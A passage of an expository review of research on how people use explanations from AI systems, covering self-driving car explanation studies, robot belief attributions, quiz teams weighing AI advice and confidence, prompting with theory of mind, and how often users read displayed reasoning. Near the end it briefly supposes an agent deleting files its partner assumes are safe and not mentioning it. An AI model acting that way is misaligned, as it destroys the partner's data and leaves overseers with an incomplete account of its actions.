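In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 Americans short animations of traffic seen from above and asked them to write four types of explanation of what a blue car did. The examples below are for a scene in which the car stops at a crossing.

| Type | What the writers had to give | Example |
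| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | What the car did | It turned right and stopped |
| Purpose | Why it did this over other actions, given its goal | It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe |
| Mechanism | How the scene influenced it | The waiting pedestrians made it stop |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the scene that would alter its actions | With no pedestrians, it would have driven on |

Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations, not including the descriptions. They rated purposes and mechanisms as slightly better than counterfactuals (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, where 0 means no difference). The effect on trust was even weaker. Of the features that raters judged, the best predictor of an explanation's rating was how much it seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. Whether the writers believed that the car drove itself made no detectable difference.

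This is not evidence against contrast cases, because the prompt for purposes was itself a contrastive question about why the car acted as it did "over different actions". The prompt for counterfactuals was about what would have to change in the scene, which matters more to someone who wants to influence the outcome. Gyevnar and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with very simple systems, such as one that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, people found counterfactuals more satisfying than causes. Counterfactuals also helped people predict what a system would do. Most of the rated explanations (73%) combined at least two types.

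The people who wrote the explanations had seen only an animation and knew nothing about any car's software, so a popular explanation could be completely wrong about why a real self-driving car stopped. The ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether the preferred explanations help anyone predict what the car will do.

### Goals, beliefs or both

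An agent that shares only its mental states must next choose between goals and beliefs. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck report a preregistered survey of 468 people in the UK, who rated explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. If the robot had prepared a meal, for instance, the belief explanation was that a usual mealtime was near. Each person rated seven explanations of each type from 1 to 7, so the total for each type could range from 7 to 49.

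The median was 42 for explanations that gave both a goal and a belief, 38 for a belief alone, 36 for a goal alone and 20 for restating the action. The difference between beliefs and goals wasn't significant, though beliefs came out ahead once Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for the restatements. The combined explanations also contained the most information. A combination of two beliefs might have scored as well, but the survey didn't include one.

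Explanations that gave only the goal did fairly well here but very poorly in the kitchen survey, most likely because of what people already knew. Wang and colleagues' participants knew what the user had ordered, so they learned nothing new from hearing the goal. Kopecka and colleagues' participants read only what the robot had done, and Gyevnar and colleagues didn't tell their raters where the car was going. If prior knowledge is the reason, no fixed ranking of goals and beliefs will suit every partner. Someone who gave a coding agent its task will gain little from hearing the overall goal again, but may not know about a goal the agent adopted in the fourth hour.

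### Beliefs about beliefs

People can also assume that a robot knows what others intend. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, showed 155 people a video of a robot keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. A person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Nineteen percent of participants predicted that the robot would still find the ball. The researchers interpret this as crediting the robot with a belief about the person's intentions. Robots generally have no working theory of mind, so these participants expected more than the robot could do.

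Thellman and de Graaf report that participants who made this assumption were less willing to accept unfair offers from a virtual version of the robot in a later game. But the assumption made no difference to participants' answers when Thellman and colleagues asked directly about the robot's ability to reason about other minds. Seeing the robot find the ball changed people's answers but not how they played. A questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the assumption's effect on behaviour.

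Thellman and Ziemke (2020) found that people struggle to keep track of even a robot's simpler beliefs, those about what it perceives and knows of the objects around it. A partner who makes a backup by hand may similarly assume that the coding agent noticed, and so not think to mention it.

### What quiz teams did with AI advice

Surveys record people's opinions of explanations that researchers give them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead observed what 23 experienced quiz players did with AI teammates over 24 games. The 16 AI systems came from different builders and varied widely in accuracy.

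Some questions went to whoever answered first, and a wrong answer could lose a team points. Before such a question, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so it had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer. One AI interrupted a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately. An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether teams muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more with muting than the researchers estimate they would have without it, but 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal.

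On other questions, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence level and an explanation, and made a final choice. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. One researcher watched the recordings and noted what teams relied on when they changed their answers. In 55% of the cases analysed, they adopted an answer that both AIs gave, and it was always right, partly because the analysis left out questions for which nobody had the right answer. The table covers the other 307 cases, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

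| What guided the team | Decisions | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own knowledge | 231 | 210 (91%) |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| No clear basis | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| An AI's confidence | 11 | 6 (55%) |

Eleven decisions are too few to judge confidence by. But Gor and colleagues also found that picking an answer by the AIs' confidence did little better than chance when the people and the AIs disagreed. A confidence of 90% from one system didn't mean the same as 90% from another, which is a problem for any partner who works with several agents and receives only their verdicts.

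The explanations did better, and one case suggests why. A team agreed with one of its AIs, which was 95% confident. The second AI disagreed with 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the wording of the question. The team switched to the second AI's answer and was right. The players could check the citation against the question in front of them, and they may have relied on explanations mainly when they could check them this way.

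Explanations were more likely to come with a correct answer when a language model rated them as coherently reasoned and showing a good understanding of the question. Teams, however, tended to choose explanations that contained quotations and resembled the question's wording. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only quality that ranked high for both correctness and teams' choices.

Agreement with an AI could also mislead a team. In 31 cases, a team's wrong guess matched one AI's answer while the other AI was right, and the team failed to switch in 20 of them. Teams missed the help in only 19 of the 967 other cases in which they were wrong and an AI could have helped.

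All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly varied the explanations or confidence levels. An AI may give better explanations on questions that are easy for it.

### Asking with the AI's knowledge in mind

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses data from 667 people who, unlike the quiz players, could question their AI partner about an answer. The participants answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models from 2024. Working with the stronger model raised accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with the weaker one by 16.

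Language models then rated people's prompts for signs of theory of mind, such as adapting a request to what the AI was likely to know. People with higher ratings tended to do better in the joint task than their solo results would suggest. The ratings correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative skill unrelated to solo ability, accounting for about 5% of its variation. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that theory of mind predicts joint but not solo performance. Their evidence that it doesn't predict solo performance is an estimated link of 0.40 with an interval of −0.16 to 0.99, which is consistent with no link but also with a substantial one.

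The same person also tended to get better responses from the AI on questions where their prompts showed more theory of mind than usual for them. A fixed trait, such as long experience with chatbots, can't easily explain that. But the theory-of-mind ratings come from the prompts themselves, and a well-specified prompt may get a better response whether or not its writer thought about the AI's knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for the prompts' length and readability, but say they still can't establish a cause. Individual human raters also agreed poorly about which prompts showed theory of mind.

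They applied the same analysis to Bansal, Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which people received an AI's advice but couldn't reply. People with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. In the conversations, people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. The tasks and the AIs also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Still, a person who can ask follow-up questions supplies part of the explanation context with each one, including facts that the AI lacks.

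### How often people look at the reasoning

No AI company appears to have published how often users open the reasoning that its assistant displays. The closest thing to a record is a 2026 post by bcherny, a member of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He wrote that the interface hides the model's thinking by default "since most people don't look at it", but gave no figure. Hiding the thinking also makes responses faster, because the system doesn't have to summarise it. Users can turn the summaries back on, but a later count of how many people read them would partly reflect the default setting.

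Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that the share of free users using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures count people who used a reasoning model whether or not they read its reasoning, so they don't show how many people want to read it.

*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) reports a small user study of Hippo, a display that turns a model's reasoning into a tree that users can edit. One participant had long wanted to edit a model's reasoning, but people interacted little with the tree, and some saw no need for the reasoning steps. Another participant read a lot of the reasoning but doubted that this would be practical every time. Most still said they would want to double-check the reasoning if they were seeking advice for themselves.

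### Why preference, correlation and benefit can differ

People who rate an explanation can judge whether it is clear and answers their question, but they usually can't tell what it left out or whether it would have led them to a better decision. So players could appreciate seeing the fetcher's beliefs without scoring any higher, and seeing the reasoning could lead hiring managers to agree even when they had good grounds to disagree.

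People also may not want an explanation that would help them. They want explanations more when an action surprises them, but a harmful action can look routine, as when an agent deletes files that its partner assumes are safe to delete. The partner wouldn't ask about the deletion, and an agent that explains only unexpected actions wouldn't mention it.

Records of use have a different weakness because people choose when to read the reasoning. In an invented example, a partner receives 200 recommendations, half easy to judge and half hard, and reads the reasoning mostly for the hard ones.

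| Correct decisions | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner read the reasoning | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 |
| Partner didn't read it | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 |

The partner does better with the reasoning in both kinds of case, but the totals make reading it look harmful. The opposite bias can occur if people read reasoning mainly when they know enough to check it, as the quiz players may have done. Their success would then make the reasoning look more useful than it would be to everyone else.

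Even an exact count of how often users open the reasoning would be a poor measure of its value. A partner who opens it for one recommendation in a hundred may do so on the night of the migration, when a mistake could destroy two days of records.
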